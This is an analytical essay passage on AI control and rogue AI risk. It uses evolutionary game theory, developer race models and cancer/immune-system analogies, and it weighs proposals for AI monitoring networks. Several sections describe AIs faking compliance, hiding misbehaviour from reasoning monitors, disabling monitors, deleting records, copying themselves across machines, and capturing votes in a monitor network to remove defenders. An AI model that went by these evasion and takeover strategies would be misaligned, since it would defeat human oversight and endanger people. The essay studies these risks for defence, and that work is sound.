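Real compliance grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12.3 and 55.6 per cent. Below that range, open selfishness does best. Above it, the occasional mistaken penalty harms compliant AIs so much that pretending to comply does better. Lo and Zhao cite a real case from 2025 in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

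Better inspection helps more than harsher punishment. If inspectors misjudged only 5 per cent of AIs, any penalty above about 11 per cent would favour real compliance, but if they misjudged 30 per cent, no penalty would do so. These figures depend on the assumed costs, and Lo and Zhao warn that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

Good behaviour can also fade once people lose control. Suppose helping people reduces an AI's reproduction by 5 per cent per generation, failures are rare and people no longer reward helpful AIs. After 50 generations, the ratio of fully helpful AIs to selfish ones falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value. But selection can be slow, and people could mistake the delay for lasting success. In three simulated cases, AIs still helped people in at least 87 per cent of their actions on average during the first human generation after control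 ended, but the long-run figures were between 20 and 48 per cent.

### AIs that refuse to trade with selfish AIs

In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang (2026) asks whether AIs could keep one another in line without any human control. Chassang simulated 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. An OpenAI language model, GPT-6 Luna, made every farm's decisions by following a short list of principles. Barley and hops farms had to trade with each other to make beer. Each farm then decided how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in taking over other farms.

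Farms could read each other's principles before trading. In each of 100 rounds, 40 farms closed, and the farms that had invested most were the most likely to pass their principles on to the replacements. The model also revised every farm's principles after each round, so the principles could drift.

Chassang compared four sets of starting principles. Altruists return at least half of their beer to humans. Enforcers do the same and refuse to trade with farms that do not commit to returning at least 40 per cent. Norm enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that are not selective about their own trading partners. Pragmatic norm enforcers give less when a partner does not share with humans, and relax their trading rules when farms in general become less generous. The results are averages over ten runs for each set.

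| Starting principles | Beer given to humans | Share of all beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 2,371 | 13.9 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Enforcer | 3,412 | 21.6 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Norm enforcer | 3,472 | 26.7 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 4,334 | 33.0 per cent | 77 per cent |

Refusing to trade with selfish farms protected the humans' share, but the strictest farms turned down so many trades that humans received hardly more beer from them than from ordinary enforcers. Generosity declined under all four sets, and for the first three it averaged only about 6 per cent over the last 20 rounds.

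A simplified mathematical version shows why enforcement fails. While selfish farms are rare, enforcers shut them out of trade. As selfish farms become common, they find plenty of partners among themselves and keep all their beer, so each type's advantage grows with its share of the population. If enforcers give away half of their beer, they lose ground once selfish farms exceed a third of the population. In a population of ten, a single selfish farm has about a 2.6 per cent chance of taking over from nine enforcers, compared with about 0.005 per cent for a single enforcer among nine selfish farms. If either type occasionally turns into the other, the population ends up selfish more than 99 per cent of the time.

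Pragmatic enforcers avoid this trap in theory by giving humans nothing while the enforcers are a minority, then giving again once they are a large enough majority. This makes their restraint easier to preserve but harder to trust, because at least until it has won, an AI that drops its principles when they become too great a disadvantage looks much like an unlimited AI that never held them.

The scheme also depends on AIs being able to tell which principles other AIs actually follow. A single-goal AI could publish a good list of principles and ignore it. Chassang acknowledges that it may be difficult to check whether an agent applies its principles to every decision, and suggests that AIs could judge one another by observed choices instead. He adds that this policing cannot work if production becomes heavily concentrated, because the largest producers would no longer need partners.

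### Competition for users

Users can also benefit from competition between AIs that all have the wrong aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AIs made by drug companies. Each AI aims to help patients but also to sell its own company's drug. Because one company's gain from a sale is another's loss, the biases cancel and the average of the AIs' aims matches the doctor's.

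Suppose two companies each sell a drug that is best for a different half of the patients, and each offers a doctor an AI adviser. The doctor will choose one. If the doctor chooses the first AI and it always recommends its own company's drug, half of the patients get the wrong treatment and the second company sells nothing. The second AI can do better for its company and for patients by giving honest advice, because the doctor will then choose it.

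Collina and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume the user's aims are close to some weighted average of the AIs' aims, though no single AI's aims have to be. Suppose the user tests the AIs and picks the best one. In equilibrium, where no AI can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the user does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned AI. The shortfall is at most twice the gap between the weighted average and the user's aims.

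To test whether such averages exist, they asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then to judge them again under 100 reworded versions of its instructions. The best weighted combination of the 100 versions reproduced the original judgements with about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single version. For predictions of people's film ratings, the reduction was between 71 and 75 per cent. The weights matter, because a simple average did worse than the best single version on the film ratings.

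The result fails if the AIs share a bias. If every drug company values selling an unnecessary drug more than the patient's health, no AI has a reason to advise against taking it. Rivalry also would not protect people from AIs whose goals all favoured less human oversight. The proof also assumes that each AI commits to its behaviour in advance and that the user can work out which AI is best. An AI that behaves well only during testing violates the first assumption. This kind of competition can improve ordinary products, but it gives much less protection against a single-goal AI that expects to no longer need users.

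### Developers that race

Developers, who choose most of an AI's limits, also compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first, even though a careless winner may cause a disaster that harms everyone.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a small example. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. A team's score is its skill, a random number between 0 and *K*, minus *s*, and the highest score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each of them chooses

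s = K / (n × e)

or full safety if the result is above 1. At this level, a small cut in safety no longer pays. It would raise a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *K*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. But it would also make a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*.

With *K* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With four teams, it ends in disaster three-quarters of the time. If two teams each value a rival's safe victory half as much as their own, both choose full safety. Doubling *K* instead has the same effect, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

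More surprisingly, *Racing to the Precipice* concludes that information about other teams increases the danger. Suppose the two teams in the example know each other's skill and *e* is 1. The weaker team gives up all safety to try to catch up, and the stronger team can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. That lead averages a third, because each team's skill is a random number from 0 to 1, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent.

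Being able to check that a rival is keeping an agreement is different from knowing how capable it is. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such checks could prevent a race between countries to build superintelligence. Because the winner might lose control of its AI, provoke a war or destroy its own democracy, they expect informed governments to prefer mutual restraint and to race only if they believe others will. They call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

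Suppose one of two rival countries values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and holding back alone at 0. It should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. If it valued racing alone at 5 instead, it would race however much it trusted the other.

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. One reason for doubt, from Rendall and colleagues, is that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears.

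### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 partly fits the race model. In February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Under the model, a company has a reason to do this, because a promise to pause alone may give the lead to a less careful rival. The Center for AI Safety criticised the decision in November, when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

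On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

A voluntary delay is consistent with the model, in which a team that knows it is ahead can use its lead to work on safety. The delay also seems to change the overall pace very little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It does not stop Anthropic's competitors or Anthropic's own smaller experiments. The delay may still be worthwhile if it produces better safeguards, which a forecast of dates does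 not measure.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Suppose it finishes a new model every ten weeks, and each model makes research 20 per cent faster than the last. Waiting would then slow its research by about 3 per cent. If a rival that did not wait started with 1 per cent of the market, and market shares followed research speed, it would need about 26 years to reach half. It would need much less time if faster research also sped up later research.

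## What cancer and the immune system show, and where the comparison fails

Selection also works inside the body. A cell that grows past its limits leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and the result is cancer. Yet animals consist almost entirely of cells that stay within their limits.

*Superintelligence is cancer*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong by April 2026, uses this fact against the argument for a single winner. PulseAugur's *Superintelligence compared to cancer in LessWrong AI discussion* gives the author's user name as testingthewaters. The essay describes imaginary bacteria living in a biofilm, a slimy mat of cells, long before the first animals. Some of them warn of a "super-cell" that grows without limit, never ages and has no need to cooperate. They say it would eat everything, and that any group that refused to produce super-cells would lose to a group that agreed.

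Tumours are made of cells like this, but those cells did not take over the Earth. Ordinary cells formed bodies, which can do far more than any single cell, however large. The essay still accepts that a superintelligence could destroy civilisation, and calls for people to become better at working together instead of building one.

One reader replied that cancer loses because it uses up the body it lives in, not because normal cells defeat it. The author partly agreed, but added that bodies also catch many faulty cells before they become tumours. Both points are true, but the reader's isn't reassuring about AI, because a rogue AI that ran out of resources after consuming everything around it would still have eliminated its rivals.

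Real biofilms also give the imaginary bacteria some reason to worry. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) reports no known mechanism that stops cells from overgrowing in a biofilm. Without one, a fast-growing lineage can use up the shared resources and make the whole population crash. Bodies avoid this by suppressing cells that break the rules, so the essay's argument depends on how they do it and whether people could do the same with AIs.

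### Limits inside the cell

Aktipis and colleagues describe cancer as cheating, meaning that a cell breaks shared rules in a way that helps it multiply, though without any intention. Cells in a healthy body follow five such rules: they divide only when they should, die when they are damaged or no longer needed, do their own tissue's job, share food and oxygen, and maintain their surroundings. In *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025) add a sixth rule, that cells stay close to the cells they work with. Cancer cells break this rule when they spread to other organs.

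Much of the enforcement happens inside each cell. Before a cell divides, proteins check its DNA for damage. One of them, p53, can stop the division while other proteins make repairs, or trigger a process that kills the cell. The gene for p53, *TP53*, is one of several tumour-suppressor genes. A cell usually needs a combination of mutations to become cancerous, because the remaining safeguards still work after one has failed.

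The structure of tissues also helps. The lining of the intestine contains millions of tiny pits, each with a few long-lived stem cells at the bottom. Their descendants do most of the lining's work, and the gut sheds them within days, so a mutation in one of them seldom lasts long enough to matter. A mutant stem cell may also have difficulty spreading beyond its own pit.

These safeguards are extremely reliable for each cell but much less reliable for the whole body. The World Health Organization's cancer agency estimated in 2024 that about one person in five develops cancer during their lifetime. In the United States the figure is about two in five. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells at any time, so even a 40 per cent lifetime risk means that only about one cell in 75 trillion starts a cancer.

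Developers also put limits inside AIs when they train them to refuse certain actions or accept correction, but these limits fail far more often. Even the best model in Gray Swan's tests cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. A single act of cheating is more like one mutation than a tumour, so the two rates measure different things. It matters more whether an AI's limits fail independently. If five limits each failed independently once in 1,000 cases, all five would fail together only once in a million billion cases. But training adjusts the whole network, so one bad round could weaken all five at once.

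### Policing by immune cells

The immune system looks for cells whose own safeguards have failed. Most cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface. Killer T cells attack cells that display unfamiliar fragments, and natural killer cells attack cells that display too few. According to *The Immune System in Cancer Pathogenesis*, researchers had largely rejected the idea that these attacks protect people from cancer, until experiments in the 1990s on mice that lacked parts of the immune system revived it.

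The immunologist Robert Schreiber and his colleagues then developed the theory of *immunoediting*, which divides the struggle between a tumour and the immune system into three phases. During *elimination*, immune cells destroy abnormal cells before a doctor could detect them. If some survive, the tumour enters *equilibrium* and persists without growing. *Novel strategies for cancer immunotherapy* notes that this phase can last for years or decades. *Escape* begins when further mutations or other changes let the tumour grow out of control.

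The immune system can make escape more likely, because it kills the cells it recognises and leaves the rest. Suppose a tumour has a million cells, of which 100 are hard to recognise. Each immune attack kills 99 per cent of the remaining ordinary cells and half of the remaining hard-to-recognise ones. After three attacks, about one ordinary cell and 12 hard-to-recognise cells are left. The tumour is almost gone, but the share of its cells that are hard to recognise has risen from 0.01 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

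Safety tests could select AIs the way an immune system selects cancer cells. If a company discards every model that fails its tests and keeps training the ones that pass, it selects for good behaviour and also for bad behaviour that the tests can't detect. Unlike an immune system, a company can keep some tests out of training and use them only to check whether the others still work.

People with weakened immune systems show how much the immune system's policing helps prevent cancer. Kidney transplant patients take drugs that suppress their immune system so that it doesn't reject the new organ. Nimmo, Elyan and colleagues (2025), in *Increased cancer risk in kidney transplant patients in Scotland*, studied 4,033 adults who received a first kidney transplant between 1997 and 2021. Of these, 770 developed cancer, 3.9 times the 194 expected from general population rates. Among patients under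 40, the rate was about seven times as high. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2017), in *Cancer risks in recipients of renal transplants*, combined 11 studies of 79,988 patients and found a cancer rate 2.89 times the normal one.

The increase varies widely by type of cancer. Skin cancers other than melanoma made up 58 per cent of the Scottish cases, while breast and prostate cancer were no more common than usual. Some of the largest increases are in cancers caused by viruses, such as Kaposi's sarcoma. *Changing patterns of cancer incidence in the early- and late-HAART periods* found that people with HIV in Switzerland had 246 times the expected rate of Kaposi's sarcoma between 1985 and 1996. Between 2002 and 2006, after better HIV treatment was introduced, they had about 23 times the expected rate.

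Kidney disease also accounts for part of the increase in cancer among transplant patients. In a study from Catalonia, *Cancer risks in people on dialysis and kidney transplant recipients*, people on dialysis had 2.11 times the normal cancer rate and transplant patients had 3.82 times. Without non-melanoma skin cancers, the figures were much closer, at 1.86 and 2.27.

Taken at face value, a three- to fourfold increase means the immune system normally prevents two-thirds to three-quarters of the cancers that would otherwise develop. The true share could be higher, because the drugs only weaken immunity, or lower, because kidney disease may account for some of the increase. Even so, the limits inside cells must prevent many more cancers than the immune system does, since they keep nearly all of the body's trillions of cells from becoming cancerous.

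If the same is true of AIs, outside monitoring is a useful second defence but a poor substitute for self-restraint. A single-goal AI has no limits of its own, so monitoring would be the only defence left. This is a problem for anyone who uses the comparison to dismiss the threat from such an AI.

### Why elephants and whales get so little cancer

Large animals ought to have a terrible problem with cancer. Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, gives the chance that at least one cell becomes malignant as

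1 − (1 − p)^C

where p is the chance for each cell and C is the number of cells. If p is one in a million, an animal with 10,000 cells has about a 1 per cent chance of cancer. With a million cells the chance is 63 per cent, and with three million it is 95 per cent.

The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in the 1970s that animals don't follow this pattern. People have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but don't get vastly more cancer. This is called *Peto's paradox*, and elephants and whales are more extreme examples of it.

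In 2025, biologists argued about whether the paradox exists. Butler, Baker and colleagues compared 263 species in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (2025) and found that larger ones get more cancer. Simons replied that the increase is tiny compared with what the formula predicts. In the data he discusses, cancer rises from about 2.5 to 7 per cent while body mass rises about 3,000-fold. Compton, Vincze and colleagues made the same objection in *Paradoxical indeed* (2025). The dispute is largely about what the word "paradox" should mean, since both sides think that large animals evolved better defences.

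Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, while people have one. Butler and colleagues estimate that an Asian elephant has the cancer rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. Bowhead whales, which can live for 200 years, seem to repair their DNA unusually well. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* notes that these defences use energy and involve trade-offs with other vital functions, much as limits on an AI can reduce its output.

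Peto's paradox is the best evidence in biology that safety can keep up as numbers grow. If each AI becomes more reliable, a world with a million AIs need not have 1,000 times as many disasters as a world with a thousand. But elephants had millions of years to improve their defences, and Compton and colleagues warn that when a species grows quickly, its defences against cancer may lag behind. The lag could be extreme for AIs. If their number rises tenfold each year while the chance that any one of them goes rogue only halves, the expected number of rogue AIs rises fivefold each year, from 0.01 to 1.25 in three years.

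### Tumours that disable their opponents or spread

Some tumours suppress the immune response as well as hiding from it. *Human biomarker navigator* describes three common changes in tumours that escape the immune system. Their cells produce more of a protein, PD-L1, that switches off the T cells attacking them. They attract cells that normally calm the immune system. They also display fewer of the fragments that T cells use to recognise them. A rogue AI could similarly disable the programs that monitor it, win over the AIs or people in charge of those programs, and remove evidence from its records. Cotra fears something similar inside AI companies.

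Cancer cells can also start cooperating again. Maley and colleagues describe clusters of tumour cells that break away and travel together, which makes them better at spreading. So even if rogue AIs begin as separate failures, defenders can't assume they will stay separate, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

Most cancers die with their host, but a few spread from one animal to another. Tasmanian devils pass living tumour cells to one another by biting. Biologists first noticed the disease in 1996, and it has since reduced some local populations by more than 80 per cent. All the tumours come from a single devil that died decades ago. A second contagious cancer appeared in the same species in 2014. Dogs have one that spreads mainly through mating and began in a dog that lived several thousand years ago. Aktipis and colleagues mention a blood cancer that affects up to 95 per cent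 of softshell clams in some populations, and other researchers have since found that it spreads from clam to clam.

A contagious tumour is a better comparison for a rogue AI than an ordinary tumour is, because it can spread to a new host and outlive the first, just as an AI can copy itself to another computer and survive the loss of the original. These tumours weaken the argument that unlimited growth always destroys itself. They also give some reason for hope, since none is known to have wiped out its host species. The dog tumour often shrinks without treatment, and some Tasmanian devils have developed resistance to theirs. Conservationists have also moved healthy devils to an island that the disease had not reached.

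Isolation could protect some computers as well. Power stations and backup systems with no connection to other networks are harder for an AI to reach, though an AI may persuade someone to connect them. The larger difference is speed. The disease spreads when devils bite each other, so it took many years to cross Tasmania, and the devils had several generations to evolve. An AI could copy itself around the world in hours if it found enough poorly protected machines powerful enough to run it.

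### When the immune system attacks the body

A stronger immune system is not always better. A 2023 study of the medical records of 22 million people in Britain found that about one in ten had an autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks healthy tissue. In type 1 diabetes, for example, it destroys the cells that make insulin.

Cancer treatment involves the same trade-off. Drugs called checkpoint inhibitors remove some of the restraints on T cells, including the one that PD-L1 activates. In CheckMate 067, a large trial in advanced melanoma, 52 per cent of patients who received two of these drugs were alive after five years, compared with 44 per cent of those who received only one, nivolumab. But the combination caused severe side effects in 59 per cent of patients, compared with 23 per cent for nivolumab alone.

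A defence against rogue AIs would probably make similar mistakes, because rogue AIs would be rare among harmless ones. Suppose 100 out of a million agents are rogue, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 99 rogue agents and about 10,000 harmless ones. If it shut them all down, about 99 per cent of the shutdowns would be mistakes. If it waited for a person to check each case, it would make fewer mistakes but give the rogue agents more time. The filters that prevented Hugging Face's staff from analysing an attack are a small example of a defence harming the people it should have helped.

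### Using competition to hold a cancer in check

Doctors usually try to kill as many cancer cells as possible. If a few cells resist the drug, this removes all their competitors, and the tumour that grows back is resistant. *Adaptive therapy* is meant to prevent this by keeping alive some cells that the drug can kill. Doctors stop giving the drug once the tumour has shrunk and resume when it has grown back. During the break, the treatable cells compete with the resistant ones for space and food.

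Suppose resistant cells make up 1 per cent of a tumour. With no competitors, they double every month and regrow the tumour to its original size in less than seven months. If competition from treatable cells slows their growth to 10 per cent a month, the resistant cells take about four years to reach that size.

In a trial published in 2022, the oncologist Jingsong Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on advanced prostate cancer. They paused the drug abiraterone whenever a blood marker of the disease fell by half, and resumed it when the marker returned to its starting level. In the 17 men who received this treatment, the disease took a median of 33.5 months to progress, compared with 14.3 months in 16 men who received the drug continuously. The trial was small and the researchers did not assign the men to groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the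 gap.

Applied to AI, adaptive therapy suggests that removing every slightly faulty system could help worse ones spread. If a regulator shut down all AIs that cheated in detectable ways, those that cheated undetectably could take over their customers and chips. Leaving some faulty but manageable AIs in the market might slow the spread of the undetectable cheaters.

Adaptive therapy has serious weaknesses as a model for containing a single-goal AI. It works best when resistant cells grow more slowly than treatable ones in the absence of the drug, but hiding its aims may not slow an AI in the same way. Doctors can also measure the tumour and restart the drug, while regulators may have no reliable measure of hidden misbehaviour and no effective remedy for it. And adaptive therapy usually delays a cancer instead of curing it, though a delay could still be valuable if people used it to develop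 better defences.

Another approach is to correct the faulty cells. Doctors treat one rare leukaemia with a form of arsenic and a form of vitamin A that makes immature cancer cells develop into normal blood cells. The combination cures more than nine in ten patients whose disease is not at high risk of returning. The nearest equivalent is retraining a faulty AI, which should work best on an AI that accepts correction, whereas a single-goal AI has a reason to resist.

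### What an AI can do that a tumour cannot

Tumours evolve through chance mutations, without planning, and the mutations that help a cell multiply become more common. A tumour can't study the immune system, pretend to be healthy until a particular date or give up growth now for a better opportunity later. Unless it is contagious, each cancer also has to evolve its methods of escape from scratch. An AI could read about previous attempts and start with the methods that worked.

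The essay addresses the objection that a superintelligence would be far stronger, relative to a person, than a cancer cell is relative to a normal cell. It answers that people should compare a superintelligence with the whole of human civilisation, as they compare a tumour with a whole body. It adds that, for a cell, losing all limits on growth is an enormous gain in power.

The first answer is good, because an AI must overcome its opponents' combined strength. The second is weaker, because a cancer cell is much better than its neighbours at multiplying but no better at understanding the body or predicting what a doctor will do. An AI's advantage could lie in understanding and prediction.

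A tumour also starts as one cell among about 30 trillion, whereas a rogue AI might start in a leading company's data centre with a noticeable share of the world's computing power. If it had 1 per cent, it would need fewer than seven doublings to match the world's total, while a single cell would need about 45 to match the number of cells in a body. This would give defenders far less time to notice the AI.

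Like a tumour, an AI currently depends on its surroundings, because people run the power stations and make the chips it needs. An AI that killed those people too early would destroy itself. Unlike a tumour, it could predict this and wait until machines could do their work.

The cells of a body also have a reason to cooperate that AIs may lack. Nearly all of them descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes. A skin cell that kills itself loses nothing in evolutionary terms, because its genes survive through the body's eggs or sperm. Aktipis and colleagues point out that shared descent reduces conflict but isn't necessary for cooperation, since unrelated bacteria can cooperate in biofilms. AIs from competing companies have no such common interest, and a single-goal AI gains nothing by sacrificing itself for rival AIs.

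The copies of a single-goal AI would share an aim even more closely than the cells of a body share genes. A million copies working together would therefore resemble the new, well-organised body, while people and their assorted AIs would resemble the loose biofilm that it outgrew. The essay is right that cooperation made bodies powerful, but biology gives no reason to think that only the side working under limits would have that advantage.

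Another critic objects to any comparison between unaligned AI and disease. Disease is a departure from health, so a body often recovers once the cause is gone. AI has no natural healthy state to return to, because a paperclip maximiser in perfect working order would still be a disaster. Monitors that look for malfunctions might therefore find nothing wrong with it.

### One civilisation and many chances to fail

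Bodies have good defences because animals with poor ones tended to die before they could reproduce. Cancer still kills about one man in nine and one woman in twelve worldwide, according to the World Health Organization's cancer agency, but other people survive and have children, so a species can lose many members and still become better defended over time. Human civilisation is like a single patient, because if a rogue AI destroys it, no better-defended civilisation will take its place.

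Maley and colleagues count at least ten separate origins of complex multicellular life. That is strong evidence that limited units can form large, lasting groups and suppress members that break the rules. It proves that containment is possible. But nobody knows how many early groups of cells collapsed because their defences were too weak, so we can't use these successes to estimate how likely containment is.

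The formula that Simons uses for cancer also applies to rogue AIs, with p as the chance that one of them gets past the defences and C as the number that try. If the defences stop 99.9 per cent of them and 1,000 try independently, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

The table shows how this changes with better defences or more attempts.

| Share of rogue AIs stopped | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
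|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 63 per cent | over 99.9 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 63 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 1 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 99.999 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 9.5 per cent |

If the number of attempts rises tenfold, defences must fail a tenth as often to keep the risk the same. A high success rate against individual AIs is therefore not enough to make civilisation safe.

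The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 1,000 AIs used the same trick, and there was a 0.1 per cent chance that the defences could not stop it, the chance of any escape would be only 0.1 per cent, but all 1,000 would escape if the trick worked. Defenders can also learn from each failed attempt, which lowers the risk from later attempts unless the AIs learn faster.

An AI that escaped would still have to gain a decisive advantage. If each escaped AI had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of a single winner would be only about 1 per cent, even with a 63 per cent chance of an escape. The calculation is therefore alarming only if most escapes are irreversible, as they might be for an AI that was already far ahead.

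Safeguards have more chances to fail the longer they have to work. A LessWrong commenter writing as random developer uses cancer to argue that alignment will eventually fail. The body's safeguards slowly break down, and an animal that lives long enough generally gets cancer. The commenter expects an AI that can learn from experience to drift in the same way, and sees a pause in AI development as something like chemotherapy, which may only delay the problem. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a company can restore an AI from a stored version, while a body can't replace all its cells with verified copies of the original. Restoring the AI helps only if the company still controls it and the stored version was sound.

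People could try to reduce the danger by giving one world authority the power to suppress every rogue AI. A world united in this way might defend itself better than many small civilisations could, as elephants resist cancer better than their size would suggest. But if its defences failed even once, no other civilisation would be left to carry on. Several independent civilisations, perhaps on different planets, would be closer to the way life has survived cancer, with relatives carrying on after one animal dies, but they would also give rogue AIs more places to start.

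### Proposals for an AI immune system

Some researchers want to give societies of AIs an immune system. They usually argue that people are too slow to supervise large numbers of agents. In January 2026, for example, more than 37,000 agents joined the AI social network Moltbook within days, and human moderators couldn't follow the manipulation that developed there.

In one proposal, thousands of agents would watch each other for unusual behaviour. An agent could do this without fully understanding the others or being cleverer than them. If enough agents flagged the same one, the network would slow it down, isolate it or switch it off. Like an immune system, the network would respond to threats after they appeared instead of trying to predict them all. It would also keep working if any single agent were corrupted.

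Voting makes such a network more reliable as long as the monitors are honest and make independent mistakes. Suppose nine monitors watch an agent, each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a rogue one, and five votes are enough to isolate it. They will isolate a rogue agent about 98 per cent of the time. If the rogue AI secretly controls four of the monitors, the other five must all recognise it, and the chance drops to about 33 per cent.

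The rogue AI could also use the network to remove its opponents. If each honest monitor wrongly flags a harmless agent 5 per cent of the time, five of nine will do so only about once in 30,000 cases. If the rogue AI controls four votes, it needs only one of the other five monitors to make a mistake, which happens 23 per cent of the time. It could keep accusing the best defenders until the network had removed them.

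*Principles of cooperation across systems* notes that cheats are harder to detect and suppress in larger groups, whether of cells or people. Dividing the network into small, separate groups might help, much as the pits in the intestine limit the spread of a mutant cell. A company could give each group of agents its own computers and permissions, so that a group that went wrong could not easily affect the others, but it would lose some of the benefits of letting all its agents work together.

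The monitors also need a standard for deciding which behaviour is harmful. The immune system learns which cells belong to the body as it develops, and some supporters of an AI immune system hope that AIs could work out their own standards in a similar way. They argue that AIs would benefit from a stable society, and so would keep the rules that support it even after people could no longer enforce them. But a society of AIs could be stable and still treat people badly. An immune system protects the body it belongs to, and an AI immune system might count people as outsiders. People could set the standards instead, but the monitors would then depend on human control, which supporters of the idea expect to weaken.

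Computer security has defences that grew out of an early infection. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, describes how Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm in November 1988. Within a day it infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Some institutions disconnected themselves for days, and the community set up a permanent emergency team in response. People had time to learn from the worm because it did little lasting damage and could not adapt to those removing it. An AI immune system could develop in the same way from incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, provided companies report them and the first AI to get past the defences is still weak enough to stop.
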